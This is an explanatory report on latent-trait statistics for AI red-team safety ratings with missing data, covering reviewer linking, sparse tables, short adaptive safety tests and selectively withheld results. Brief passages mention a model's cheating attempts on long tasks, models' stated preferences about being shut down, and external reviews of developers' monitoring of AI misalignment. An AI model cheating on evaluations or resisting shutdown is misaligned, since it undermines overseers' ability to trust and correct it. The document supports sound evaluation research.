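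Part of the disagreement arises because the video study correlates adjustments, while the other study correlates examinees' estimates. An examinee's estimate depends largely on that examinee's own ratings, which stay the same when the linking set shrinks. The adjustment is only the correction to the raw score, so it is much more sensitive to a weak link. The video study's measure is more relevant to a red-team analyst, because the correction is the reason for fitting the model. Yeates and colleagues suggest other explanations, including a threshold at about three or four performances and their linking of groups of examiners rather than individuals.

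Even their higher figures may overstate reliability, because the three-video and four-video adjustments share three videos. When they compared adjustments based on two different pairs of videos, the median correlation was only 0.58. By the standard formula for lengthening a test, adjustments based on all four videos would have a reliability of roughly 0.73. Missing examiners also lowered the correlation. The median was still 0.95 with 60% of examiners taking part, but it fell to 0.78 at 50%, and one combination of examiners gave 0.29.

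In simulations, the necessary overlap grows with the size of the exercise and the share of empty cells. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, linked a new test to an earlier one through raters and tasks that appeared in both. A link counted as accurate if the error was about as low as it would have been had the two tests not needed linking. The table adds together the shared raters and shared tasks, because either kind helped:

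| Size of the new test | Cells missing | Smallest adequate overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 examinees, 10 raters | 80% | About 6 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 80% | About 10 |
| 1,000 examinees, 20 raters | 90% | About 12 |

John Michael Linacre, who developed Facets, had earlier suggested a rule of thumb of at least five shared raters and five shared tasks. That was more than Uto's smaller tests needed, but it narrowly failed in both of the larger ones. When about half the shared raters and tasks changed slightly between tests, one or two more were needed.

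Which items reviewers share may matter as much as how many. In *Strengthening the Ties That Bind*, all raters of an English speaking test scored six benchmark recordings besides their normal work. According to Yeates and colleagues' summary, using more recordings did not consistently improve the link, and strong performances linked raters better than weak ones. *Using Linkage Sets to Improve Connectedness in Rater Response Model Estimation* favours a large set covering the full range of scores. But Wind and Jones (2018), in *Exploring the Influence of Range Restrictions on Connectivity in Sparse Assessment Networks*, found that a mismatch in score range between linking and ordinary ratings did not systematically reduce precision. The case for sharing borderline responses is stronger for binary safety ratings, because a response that every reviewer calls safe cannot reveal differences in their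 severity.

Adjusting scores for reviewers' strictness can make them less accurate if the link between reviewers is weak. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, simulated exams with known true scores. When the groups of examiners were equally strict on average, adjustment barely improved the scores and sometimes made them less accurate, because it added error from the link. When the groups differed by 20% of the scale, adjustment removed up to 71% of the error. That condition is close to ideal for adjustment, since the simulation always gave the abler students to the stricter examiners, which hid the difference between the groups in the raw scores. Reviewers of AI outputs seem to differ enough for adjustment to be worthwhile, but adjusting with a small linking set could still make ratings less accurate if a panel's reviewers happen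 to be about equally strict.

### Repairing a split design

The best repair is to collect the missing ratings. In the broken example, reviewer 1 could rate C or reviewer 2 could rate A. Winsteps advises running the analysis while ratings are still coming in, so that a few reviewers can switch groups if the design is split. An organiser can also test the plan beforehand with made-up data.

If no more ratings can be collected, the analyst can use group anchoring, which sets the average risk of each unconnected group to the same value. In the broken example, this assumes C's risk equals the average of A's and B's. Reviewer 2 must then be 1.52 logits stricter than reviewer 1, and A comes out 0.67 logits riskier than C. The analyst could instead assume the reviewers are equally strict, which makes C 0.85 logits riskier than A. The Winsteps documentation recommends trying both kinds of assumption.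 Here they rank A and C in opposite orders, and the analyst cannot tell from the ratings which is right.

Approximately equal averages are plausible if the organiser assigned variants to groups at random. If 20 variants have risks with a standard deviation of 1 logit and are split randomly into two groups of ten, the difference between the group averages has a standard deviation of 0.45 logits. Group anchoring sets this difference to zero, so any true difference becomes an error in every comparison between the groups. If one assessor receives early checkpoints and another receives release candidates, there is no reason to expect equal averages.

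The evidence for group anchoring is mixed. *Group Anchoring in Rater‐Mediated Assessments with Sparse Designs and Rater Effects* (2026) tested it in simulations and on ratings of 75 high-school musical performances by 13 raters. Group anchoring and partially connected designs came about equally close to the student estimates from a fully connected design, especially in larger samples. Group anchoring's estimates of rater severity were less stable, so it is a poor basis for deciding which reviewers are too strict.

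Winsteps also describes a repair that does use imputation, by adding hypothetical ratings for the missing combinations with a very small weight. Even with a small weight, these ratings entirely determine how the parts compare, because no real rating provides information about that.

### Assigning red-teamers

These findings come from exams, musical performances and simulations, so applying them to red-teaming is an inference. Where access allows, they favour having each reviewer rate a few responses from every variant over having each reviewer study one or two variants in depth. Otherwise, every reviewer could rate a common set of stored transcripts. Only the reviewer would then differ between two ratings of the same transcript, which is the advantage McManus and colleagues describe for paired examiners. Automated judges can rate the whole set cheaply, and again after every update.

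The shared set of transcripts would need to be much larger than the handful of performances in exam studies, because a safe-or-unsafe verdict has only two values, while a clinical examiner's score for one video could be anything from 6 to 27. Estimating the difference between two reviewers' severities with a standard error of 0.3 logits would take about 90 shared transcripts if each reviewer flags half of them, or about 250 if each flags a tenth. This is another reason to choose borderline transcripts.

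The transcripts could come from an openly available model, which would link reviewers whose contracts don't allow them to rate any of the same variants. The analyst would then have to assume that each reviewer is equally strict about the public model and the confidential ones. Ratings of stored transcripts also measure only how people judge responses, not how good they are at provoking them. If red-teamers write their own attacks, they must all attack at least one common variant for their results to be comparable.

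## How accurate are the estimates when most ratings are missing?

Latent-trait estimates can stay accurate when two-thirds or more of the rating matrix is empty. Accuracy depends mostly on how many ratings each variant still has. A variant missing 900 of 1,000 ratings still has more data than one missing five of ten. In most studies with good results, each AI system still had dozens or hundreds of observations. The exceptions used short tests built from prompts that researchers had already tried on many other models.

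### What theory guarantees for large tables

Peng and colleagues proved a theorem about the Rasch model for tables in which chance alone decides which cells are full. In AI terms, r variants face t prompts, and each cell holds one verdict with probability p, independently of all the others. If p is large enough, the maximum likelihood estimates very probably exist, and their largest error is at most:

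C × √(log r / (rp))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and C is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The bound limits the largest error among the variant and prompt estimates in the table, once the true and estimated scales share a zero point.

The smallest workable p is of the order log r / r, because below that level some variants will probably have no verdicts. With 1,000 variants and 1,000 prompts, the expected number without a verdict is about 1,000 × e^(−1,000p). This is about seven at p = 0.5%, one at p = 0.69% (which is log r / r), and 0.001 at twice that level. An earlier theorem by Chen and colleagues (2023) required p to be well above √(log r / r), which is about 8% for this table.

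For a table of 1,000 by 1,000, the formula gives these values:

| Share of cells filled | Verdicts per variant | √(log r / (rp)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7% | 7 | 0.99 |
| 7% | 70 | 0.31 |
| 20% | 200 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0.08 |

Removing 80% of the ratings from a full table therefore makes the bound a little over twice as large. In the top row, where p stays at a fixed multiple of log r / r, the bound does not shrink as the ratings table grows, so the theorem guarantees that estimates exist but not that they become more accurate.

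The theorem also requires the Rasch model to be true and the gaps to be random. The ratio of rows to columns and the range of the true parameters must stay within fixed limits. The share of filled cells must exceed log r / r by a factor that is "sufficiently large" but unspecified.

Peng and colleagues checked the theory with simulated 1,000-by-1,000 tables. With only 7% of cells filled, the 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two people's abilities contained the true difference about 95% of the time. But the intervals were wide, at roughly ±0.73 logits, compared with ±0.29 when 42% of cells were filled. (The paper calls these figures interval lengths, but they match the margin on each side calculated from its variance formula.) The simulated abilities were spread evenly over a range of one logit, so only about 7% of pairs differ by more than 0.73 logits, while about half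 differ by more than 0.29. The intervals from the sparse table could therefore seldom show which of two people was more able.

The same dependence on the number of answers appears in real data. When Peng and colleagues fitted the model to part of a large education dataset, the standard error was 0.16 for a student with 951 answers and 0.39 for one with 121.

### Why the guarantee says little about a small panel

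Suppose five reviewers assess ten variants. With r = 5, log r / r is 32%, which must then be multiplied by the unspecified factor. If the factor were 3, the theorem would require ratings in 97% of the cells. The theorem covers tables whose numbers of rows and columns both grow without limit. Peng and colleagues leave open whether their proof extends to a table with many rows and relatively few columns. Such tables are likely here because a panel of reviewers usually stays small however many variants there are.

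Filling a small table at random also works poorly. If each of the 50 cells has a 50% chance of being filled, there is a 27% chance that at least one variant has no reviewer.

One verdict per filled cell would give each variant an average of 2.5 verdicts and a standard error of at least 1.3 logits. Red-teamers can greatly reduce this error by having each reviewer rate many responses from a variant. With 100 responses in each filled cell, the standard error from sampling could fall to about 0.13 logits, before allowing for uncertainty about the reviewers' severities. Simulations cover this case, where few cells are filled but each holds a lot of data, although the theorem does not.

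### Simulations with a known ranking

In a simulation, the researcher sets the true values and can compare the estimates with them. Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, did this for four invented evaluations, each loosely based on a real field. The table gives the rank correlation with the true order, averaged over 20 runs, where 1 is a perfect match:

| Evaluation | Systems × conditions | Cells filled | Plain averages | 2PL model |
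| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language models | 12 × 8 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Drugs in hospitals | 10 × 6 | 65% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Self-driving cars | 10 × 6 | 60% | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Security products | 8 × 6 | 67% | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Kang designed the gaps to make plain averages misleading. In the security example, a weak product faced only easy attacks, such as port scans, while the best product faced mostly hard ones, such as those by a hostile state. On plain averages, the third-best product came first and the second-best came fifth. The correlation was 0.81 in all 20 runs. Each cell held 500 trials, so chance hardly affected the averages, and the error came from the pattern of empty cells.

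A larger experiment used ten systems and ten conditions, with 150 combinations of missing data and difficulty range. When the gaps were related to difficulty, the correlation for plain averages fell to 0.24 in the worst combination, with 70% of the cells missing and a difficulty range of 5. The 2PL model's average correlation never fell below 0.993. When the gaps were random, the lowest correlation for plain averages was 0.77.

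If reviewers take the place of conditions, this resembles a red-team exercise in which lenient reviewers rate the riskiest variants. The worst combination is extreme, though, because a difficulty range of 5 is nearly twice the widest spread in severity that studies of human and automated reviewers have measured.

Kang tested the 2PL model on data generated from a 2PL model, as the paper acknowledges, so the model's assumptions were true by construction and its near-perfect scores may not carry over to real ratings. Real reviewers may be strict about one topic and lenient about another, and the simulation cannot show how much that would reduce the model's accuracy. It does show that plain averages can fail badly even when a simple model describes the data.

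The amount of data in each cell matters just as much. The larger experiment had 100 trials per cell, so a system with 70% of its cells missing still had about 300 trials. At a discrimination of 1 and a success rate of one half, that gives a standard error of about 0.12 logits, ignoring uncertainty about the conditions. With one trial per cell, the same system would have three trials and a standard error of about 1.2. If the true abilities had a standard deviation of 1 logit, errors that large would reduce the correlation between estimated and true abilities to about 0.65. The whole experiment would also yield only 30 results for estimating ten abilities, ten difficulties and ten discriminations.

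The experiment stopped at 70% missing because of Kang's rule for overlap, which requires at least two conditions for every system and at least three systems for every condition. In a ten-by-ten table, three systems for each condition fill 30 of the 100 cells, so a sparser table would break the rule. Even a table that satisfies the rule can split into unconnected groups.

In *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) tested sparser tables with only one answer per cell. They simulated 1,000 AI models answering 1,000 questions, removed up to 80% of the answers, and found that their fitting method remained accurate. This is less surprising than it may seem, because even with 80% removed, each model still had about 200 answers. With the discriminations they used, 200 answers imply a standard error of roughly 0.2 for abilities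 with a standard deviation of 1. These data also came from a 2PL model.

In the simulations, adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the question parameters. Adding models did the opposite. A red-teaming exercise with 20 variants can therefore measure each variant precisely by using more prompts, but its estimates of how sharply each prompt distinguishes between variants will remain imprecise.

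The choice of software mattered too. Kang recommends the Python program py-irt for this kind of analysis, but Qu and colleagues found it substantially less accurate than the alternatives. Another common program, mirt, failed to converge on four of six real benchmarks, each with results for 2,211 AI models. Near-identical or almost unanimous answers can cause such failures, and both are likely when most variants refuse most harmful requests.

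### Removing cells from a real table

*Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) tested sparse estimation on real AI outputs. The main dataset had 30 configurations of language models, some deliberately distorted or lazy, and 200 summarisation tasks. Because there were no correct answers to compare against, an automated judge assessed whether two responses came from the same configuration. Each configuration's score on a task depended on how well the judge could distinguish its responses from the others'. Robertson modelled these scores, which ranged from −1 to 1, as the configuration's ability minus the task's difficulty, without converting them to logits.

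Robertson set aside 20% of the cells and predicted them from the rest. The typical error was 0.111 when the fit used the other 80%, and 0.117, about 5% higher, when it used only 33% of the cells. The two fits ranked the configurations almost identically, with a correlation of 0.972.

That correlation compares the sparse ranking with the fuller one, not with a true ranking, so it can be high even when both rankings are poor. In Robertson's peer-review data, removing cells barely changed the ranking (the correlation was 0.950), but the scores were poor at separating faithful configurations from distorted ones. A randomly chosen faithful configuration would outscore a randomly chosen distorted one only about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

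Each cell also held more information than a single safety verdict, because its score averaged comparisons with the other configurations. Each configuration kept about 66 scores. Still, the result did not depend on Robertson's unusual model, since an ordinary Rasch model with logits predicted the missing scores almost as well, with an error of 0.123 compared with 0.121 in the same test. A method that first filled the gaps with averages had an error of 0.172.

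Robertson required at least three scores for every configuration and every task, and required all configurations and tasks to be linked. This became difficult to maintain below about 15% coverage. The requirement is stricter than Kang's because it rules out separate groups, but it is better treated as a minimum for fitting the model, since three scores per configuration would not be enough for a precise estimate.

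Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, are more pessimistic. They compared four ways of fitting latent-trait models, including marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling and a neural network. Their simulations covered 18,000 conditions, with question parameters and ability distributions derived from six widely used AI benchmarks. The classical methods could become infeasible on large benchmarks, and the faster methods could rank AI models unreliably when there were few of them or when their abilities were not normally distributed.

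A set of red-team variants, such as ten checkpoints and one fine-tune without safeguards, is likely to be too small and to have a non-normal distribution. More ratings per variant would make each estimate more precise but would fix neither problem. Kang's near-perfect results with eight to 12 systems do not contradict this, because those tables had at most ten conditions and at least 100 trials in every cell. The unreliable rankings came from the faster methods, so an analyst with a small matrix has good reason to use a slower classical method.

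### How few prompts can a safety test use?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the largest study of this kind on safety benchmarks, covering eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts and up to 192 AI models. Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. The others test truthfulness, refusal of harmless requests, and harm that depends on context. The researchers collected one response per model and prompt, scored the responses with each benchmark's own judge, and fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark.

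They first checked whether the prompts' discriminations were stable. They split the AI models into two random halves, fitted the 2PL model to each, and picked the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second half:

| Benchmark | Without priors | With priors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

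Some loss of apparent discrimination is inevitable because the highest estimates tend to be too high. If a prompt happens to divide the models perfectly into safe and unsafe, its estimated discrimination grows without limit unless a prior limits it. Even with priors, a quarter to a third of the apparent discrimination disappeared, with halves of up to 96 models each.

The researchers then built short tests. In an adaptive test, a program chooses each prompt after seeing the model's earlier responses. It looks for the prompt with the most information, which for a 2PL model is:

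information = a² × P × (1 − P)

Each rated prompt adds information equal to a²P(1 − P), where a is the prompt's discrimination and P is the chance of an unsafe response. The standard error of the variant's estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information. Ten prompts with a = 2 and P = 50% give a standard error of about 0.32. Ten prompts with a = 1 and P = 5% give about 1.45, and more than 200 of them would be needed to match the first ten.

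On HarmBench and two other benchmarks, score estimates based on about ten adaptively selected prompts had 18–34% less error than estimates based on ten random prompts. The resulting model rankings also closely matched those from the full benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. The advantage over random selection shrank as the tests grew longer. At 50 prompts, random selection predicted the full score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks.

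Spagliardi and colleagues ran a similar study on six safety benchmarks, with results for 29 to 82 AI models. They held back ten models at a time and measured how well short tests reproduced those models' ranking on the full benchmark. The table shows the test length at which the adaptive method first reached a correlation of 0.90, or the longest test they tried if it never did:

| Benchmark | Prompts used | Adaptive | Random |
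| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 6 of 5,694 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 51 of 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 17 of 400 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | Over 3,000 of 11,435 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| SimpleSafety | 20 of 100 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 78 of 1,273 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

On HarmBench and SafetyBench, random prompts did as well as the adaptive method or better. The SafetyBench result may partly reflect poor calibration, because only 19 models remained for estimating the parameters of more than 11,000 prompts. Poor calibration can't be the whole explanation, since WMDP also had 19 models and the adaptive method worked there. The two studies seem to disagree about HarmBench, but they used different models and different measures of success. Spagliardi and colleagues compared rankings, while the adaptive method's advantage in the larger study was mainly in predicting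 scores.

These tests often left out 95% or more of the prompts, but the matrix behind the estimates was not 95% empty, because the researchers had already run a large set of other models on nearly all the prompts. With 192 models and 5,255 prompts, a complete calibration takes about a million responses. After that, a short test can place a new variant on the existing scale. This saves money when developers will test many more variants, such as successive checkpoints, but a one-off exercise has no existing calibration to use. Both studies also measured success by agreement with the full benchmark, which may be a poor guide to risk in use.

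Missing ratings especially hurt estimates for very safe variants. On the Anthropic Red Team benchmark, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, and Spagliardi and colleagues report that the latent-trait model still separated them widely. But a model with a safety score of 0.999 on 1,000 prompts has given one unsafe response. The standard error of the logit of that score is about 1, and if half the ratings went missing at random, the only unsafe verdict would have an even chance of being lost. If that happened, the estimate would depend on the prior or on the analyst's adjustment for variants with no unsafe verdicts.

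### Why planned gaps cost less than accidental ones

An organiser who chooses which ratings to leave out can keep the design connected. With five reviewers and ten variants, 14 of the 50 possible ratings are enough, provided each one adds a new reviewer or variant to the network. If each rating is instead included at random with a probability of 28%, which also gives 14 ratings on average, at least one variant will have no ratings about 88% of the time. Losing any one rating would disconnect even the planned design, so it would be wise to include a few extra.

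Robertson's experiment shows the same advantage on a larger scale. Plans that gave each configuration a fixed share of the tasks, or each task a fixed share of the configurations, reached an error below 0.12 with about 26% of the cells filled. Filling cells independently at random gave worse results at similar coverage. According to Robertson, the plans probably did better because they guarantee every configuration or task a minimum number of scores.

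Planning also lets the organiser keep the most informative ratings. An adaptive test, for example, skips prompts that would almost certainly get the expected response. Unplanned gaps can remove the most informative ratings, as happened when METR discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating attempts and lost several of the most informative long tasks.

Accidental gaps can also cause an analysis to discard ratings that were recorded. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 169 AI models had responses on all eight benchmarks, but automated judges failed to score at least one response from 35 of them. The study's factor analysis, which looks for traits that several benchmarks share, needed a complete table, so it excluded all 35 models. A likelihood that uses only the observed ratings could have kept these models' other ratings.

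### Testing stability by deleting ratings

Analysts usually don't know the true risks, so they cannot measure accuracy directly. They can find out how much their results depend on particular ratings by deleting some, refitting the model and comparing the estimates. A basic version takes five steps:

1. Fit the model to all the existing ratings, and record the differences between variants, their ranks and their confidence intervals.
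2. Delete a random share of the ratings from each filled cell.
3. Refit with the same model and priors.
4. Repeat a few hundred times.
5. Record how often each pair of variants changes order, how much the intervals widen and how many fits fail.

The share to delete matters. If the ratings are independent and the estimates behave roughly like averages, the refitted estimates will vary around the original one by:

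spread = standard error × √(d / (1 − d))

Here d is the share deleted, and the standard error is the original estimate's. Deleting 10% gives a spread of a third of the standard error, so the results will look stable even if they are imprecise. Deleting half is a useful default because the spread then equals the standard error.

In the example with variants A, B and C, A came out 0.94 logits riskier than C, with a standard error of 0.49, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference just includes zero. If an analyst deleted 10% of the ratings and refitted the model repeatedly, the estimated difference would vary by about 0.16 logits, and A would almost always come out riskier. With half the ratings deleted, C would come out riskier about 3% of the time. Deleting only 10% would therefore make the difference look more certain than it is.

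Deleting whole cells, and then whole reviewers one at a time, shows how much the results depend on the links between reviewers. Deleting individual ratings only tests for sampling error. The three-variant example fails at the first step, because removing any of its four cells either leaves a variant unrated or splits the design into unconnected parts. If removing one reviewer from a larger matrix changes the ranking, the comparison relies heavily on that reviewer being equally strict with every variant.

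Removing a reviewer also moves the zero point of the scale, so the analyst should compare differences in θ between variants rather than the θ values themselves. The analyst should also report fits that fail or split into separate parts, because leaving them out would make the matrix look more robust than it is.

As a further check, the analyst can compare the actual number of unsafe verdicts in each deleted cell with the number the refitted model predicts. Robertson similarly reserved 20% of the cells, then refitted the model to 500 resampled versions of the rest to obtain confidence intervals. Large prediction errors may mean that there are too few ratings or that an assumption, such as constant severity, is wrong.

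A rank correlation can be high even when many neighbouring variants are indistinguishable, so it should not be the only summary of the results. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) instead calculates the probability that one AI model is more able than another, for each pair on a leaderboard of 12 models. Only a small fraction of the 66 pairs were statistically distinguishable. A red-team report should give the same rank to variants that often swap places when half the ratings are deleted.

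Deleting ratings at random imitates random gaps, so if the real gaps follow a pattern, the analyst should delete ratings in that pattern instead. For example, if one developer let outsiders rate its early checkpoints and another did not, deleting the first developer's early ratings would show how much that kind of gap changes the estimates for the remaining checkpoints.

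## What if ratings are missing because of what they would show?

Leaving an empty cell out of the likelihood is harmless only if the reason it is empty gives no extra information about the missing rating. This condition fails when a red-teamer reports successful attacks but not failed ones, and it may fail when a developer decides which results outsiders can publish. Such gaps can bias the estimate of θ no matter how many ratings remain.

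### Three kinds of gap

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when an analyst may ignore the cause of missing data. *A Two-Dimensional Multiple-Choice Model Accounting for Omissions*, a paper on skipped test questions, uses two tables in its definitions. Y is the complete rating matrix, including unrecorded ratings, and M marks which ratings are missing. Y_obs is the recorded part of Y.

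| Type of gap | Definition | Red-teaming case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing completely at random | P(M given Y) = P(M) | A lottery decides which reviewer rates which variant |
| Missing at random | P(M given Y) = P(M given Y_obs) | The organiser orders extra tests for variants that already have several unsafe verdicts |
| Missing not at random | M depends on the missing ratings, even after allowing for Y_obs | A red-teamer files successful attacks more often than failed ones |

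"Missing at random" is a misleading name, because an organiser who follows a fixed rule leaves nothing to chance. The point is that the recorded ratings are enough to explain the gaps. When they are, the probability of the whole record splits into two factors:

P(Y_obs, M) = P(Y_obs given θ, s, e) × P(M given Y_obs)

The first factor is the observed-cell likelihood. The second describes how the gaps arose and doesn't contain θ, so it cannot change which value of θ fits best. Statisticians call such gaps ignorable, though strictly the rule that produces them must also share no parameters with the model for the ratings.

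Recorded facts about a variant, like recorded ratings, can account for why other ratings are missing. In LiveCodeBench, older models faced fewer problems and tend to be weaker. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore describes the gaps as not missing at random, but a model's age is on record, and nothing suggests that evaluators skipped the particular problems a model would have failed. The joint method needs no correction for age because it gives every model its own free parameter. Marginal maximum likelihood should let the mean of the assumed ability distribution change with release date. Kang's difficulty-related gaps badly distorted plain averages, but they were also ignorable for a statistical model with a term for each condition.

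### Extra tests after a bad result

Suppose every variant is tested on 100 ordinary prompts, and any variant with 20 or more unsafe verdicts is then tested on 100 jailbreaks, which raise the log-odds of an unsafe verdict by two. Variant X has 18 unsafe verdicts and stops there. Variant Y has 22, then gets about 68 more on the jailbreaks. Y's average is now 45% and X's is 18%, although they differed by four verdicts on the same prompts. The gap between their averages is 1.32 logits, compared with 0.25 on the ordinary prompts alone. A latent-trait model with a separate term for the jailbreaks also gives 0.25.

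Ignorable gaps can still produce poor estimates when there are few ratings. If a reviewer stops testing a variant at its first unsafe response, the estimated unsafe rate is one divided by the number of attempts. For a variant with a true rate of 10%, that estimate averages about 26%. The likelihood is correct, but the estimate is based on only one unsafe verdict.

Conditional maximum likelihood is an exception to the rule that such gaps are ignorable, because it learns only from prompts where the verdicts differ, and an adaptive design can determine in advance how they differ. Imagine that a red-teamer tries 1,000 attacks on variant A and passes on to variant B only the ones that work. Both variants have θ = 0, half the attacks are strong (e = +2) and half are weak (e = −2). On average the results would be:

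| Variant | Attacks tried | Unsafe responses | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 50% |
| B | 500 | 395 | 79% |

The averages make B look riskier, because B faced mostly strong attacks. The conditional method makes A look infinitely riskier. The verdicts on A and B differ for 105 attacks, and A failed against all of them, because B never faced an attack that A had resisted. The joint method fails in the same way, because it estimates a separate strength for each attack from at most two verdicts. Marginal maximum likelihood also uses the 500 attacks that A resisted. With the right distribution of attack strengths, it estimates that A and B are equally risky.

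Psychometricians have modified the conditional method for exams in which early answers determine the later questions. The modified version considers only the patterns of answers that the rule allows. In this example the rule allows only one kind of disagreement, so there would be nothing left to compare. Sending both variants the same attacks would be simpler.

### When reviewers file unsafe findings more often

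Selective filing is missing not at random, but its effect is easy to calculate. Let p be the true share of unsafe responses, and suppose a reviewer files a share f(unsafe) of the unsafe findings and a share f(safe) of the safe ones. The odds of an unsafe verdict among the filed ratings are then:

filed odds = [f(unsafe) / f(safe)] × p / (1 − p)

The true odds are multiplied by the ratio of the two filing rates, so the logit shifts by the logarithm of that ratio. If 20 of 100 responses are unsafe, and the reviewer files all 20 but only 40 of the 80 safe ones, the ratio is 2 and the shift is ln 2, or 0.69 logits. The table shows the effect of filing even fewer safe results:

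| Share of safe results filed | Apparent unsafe rate | Shift in logits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |
| 50% | 33% | 0.69 |
| 25% | 50% | 1.39 |
| 10% | 71% | 2.30 |

In the binary model, a filed rating follows:

logit P(unsafe) = θ + [s + ln(f(unsafe) / f(safe))] + e

If the ratio is the same for every variant the reviewer sees, the extra term cannot be separated from the reviewer's severity in the fit. The reviewer looks stricter than they are, but the estimated differences in θ between variants are still correct. Epidemiologists rely on the same algebra in case-control studies, which recruit people with a disease at a much higher rate than people without it. The absolute rates are still wrong, and if the whole panel files this way, the model will overstate how often an average reviewer would call each variant unsafe.

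The cancellation is exact only in a Rasch model. In a 2PL model, a filing ratio of 2 has the same effect as 0.35 logits of extra severity on a prompt with a discrimination of 2, but 1.39 logits on a prompt with a discrimination of 0.5, so no single severity value can account for both.

If the ratio differs between variants, θ is biased. In the three-variant example, A's estimated lead over C was 0.94 logits. Suppose that reviewer 1 filed every unsafe result but only half of the safe ones for some variants. With complete files, A's lead would have been:

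| Variants that reviewer 1 filed selectively | A's lead over C with complete files |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.94 |
| A only | 0.25 |
| B only | 1.64 |
| A and B | 0.94 |

If reviewer 1 filed selectively for A alone, 0.69 of the 0.94 logits is an artefact, and the remaining 0.25 is small beside the standard error of 0.49. Selective filing for B alone distorts the comparison between A and C, even though the files on both are complete, because B links the reviewers. With complete files on B, reviewer 1 would have flagged about 5% of B's responses instead of 10%, so reviewer 1 is more lenient and A is riskier than the fit estimates.

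Uneven filing could easily happen, for example if a bounty programme pays for successful attacks on one new variant while salaried staff log every test of the others. Gaps can also make a variant look safer. An automated judge might score all of a variant's safe responses but return no verdict on half of the unsafe ones, perhaps because it declines to process the most disturbing ones. The variant's logit would then fall by 0.69.

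### A table with identifiable gaps

Missing data can be concentrated in a few models, as a study of AI models' stated preferences, rather than their safety ratings, shows. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Using five question formats, each repeated five times, gave 3,000 cells, of which 158 could not be scored. Hermes, an open-weight model, was missing 30.4% of its cells and Claude was missing 10.4%, while five models were missing none.

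Hung found two main causes. Hermes hit the response length limit in 32.4% of its responses, while no other model exceeded 0.8%. When the question asked for an exchange rate between two outcomes, Claude's scored answers were all zero, which left no differences between outcomes to analyse. But identical answers are still a result. If a variant refuses every request, a red-team analyst should keep those refusals in the matrix, since refusing is usually the safe response to a harmful request.

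The paper concludes that the answers are not missing at random because the losses are concentrated in a few models. That concentration shows only that the answers are not missing completely at random. Because the data record which model gave each answer, the gaps could still be ignorable if each model's lost answers resembled the rest of its answers. Whether they do depends on why the answers were lost. A length limit is harmless if long answers express the same preferences as short ones. Refusals are more worrying, because a model may decline to value an outcome for reasons related to the value it would have given. Claude refused 18.4% of its scored questions, and across all models the exchange-rate format had the lowest share of usable answers, at 71.9%.

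Hung's method, an analysis of variance, needs a score in every cell. The main analysis therefore dropped Hermes, Claude and Llama, discarding about 960 usable scores to remove 158 gaps. Hung also took a precaution worth copying in red-teaming by running every cell once before repeating any. If the money had run out, whole repetitions would have been missing instead of scattered cells.

### Evidence that developers withhold

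Outsiders rarely learn what a developer has left out, but one review compared private and public records. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used Anthropic's internal report of August 2026 to assess for METR whether misalignment in the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

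The public record therefore made the monitoring look better than the private one did. This is a single case, and it doesn't show that Anthropic chose the omissions to have that effect. A developer might withhold a monitoring failure because the details would help an attacker, but the public record would be just as misleading.

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review itself but redacted nothing. It redacted much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research, including most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the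 details would expose commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster.

These gaps depend on what the evidence contains, but it is hard to tell which way they bias the public picture, since much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers know where the gaps are, though, because METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

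An earlier pilot at OpenAI let evaluators disclose less. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, gave the company a 61-page report on its system for monitoring AI agents and published only a broad summary. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two groups could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. In the notation above, the public could not see M, so it did not know where the gaps were and could not correct for them.

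These are all written assessments rather than rating matrices. If developers treated individual ratings the same way, outside analysts would need at least a list of the empty cells.

### What each remedy assumes

The easiest remedy is to record why each cell is empty. *Impact of unanswered questions on examinees’ latent traits* lists reasons why exam answers go missing, including deliberate skipping, lack of knowledge, lack of time, anxiety and clerical error, and describes identifying them as crucial. A red-team log could show whether a cell is empty because nobody assigned it, access was refused, the run failed, the judge gave no verdict, or the result was never filed or was redacted. It should also record the number of attempts. If a red-teamer files 20 successful attacks and the log shows 100 attempts, the other 80 results must have been safe, so they are no longer missing. This assumes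 that the log is complete and accurate, but the people keeping it may have a reason to leave things out.

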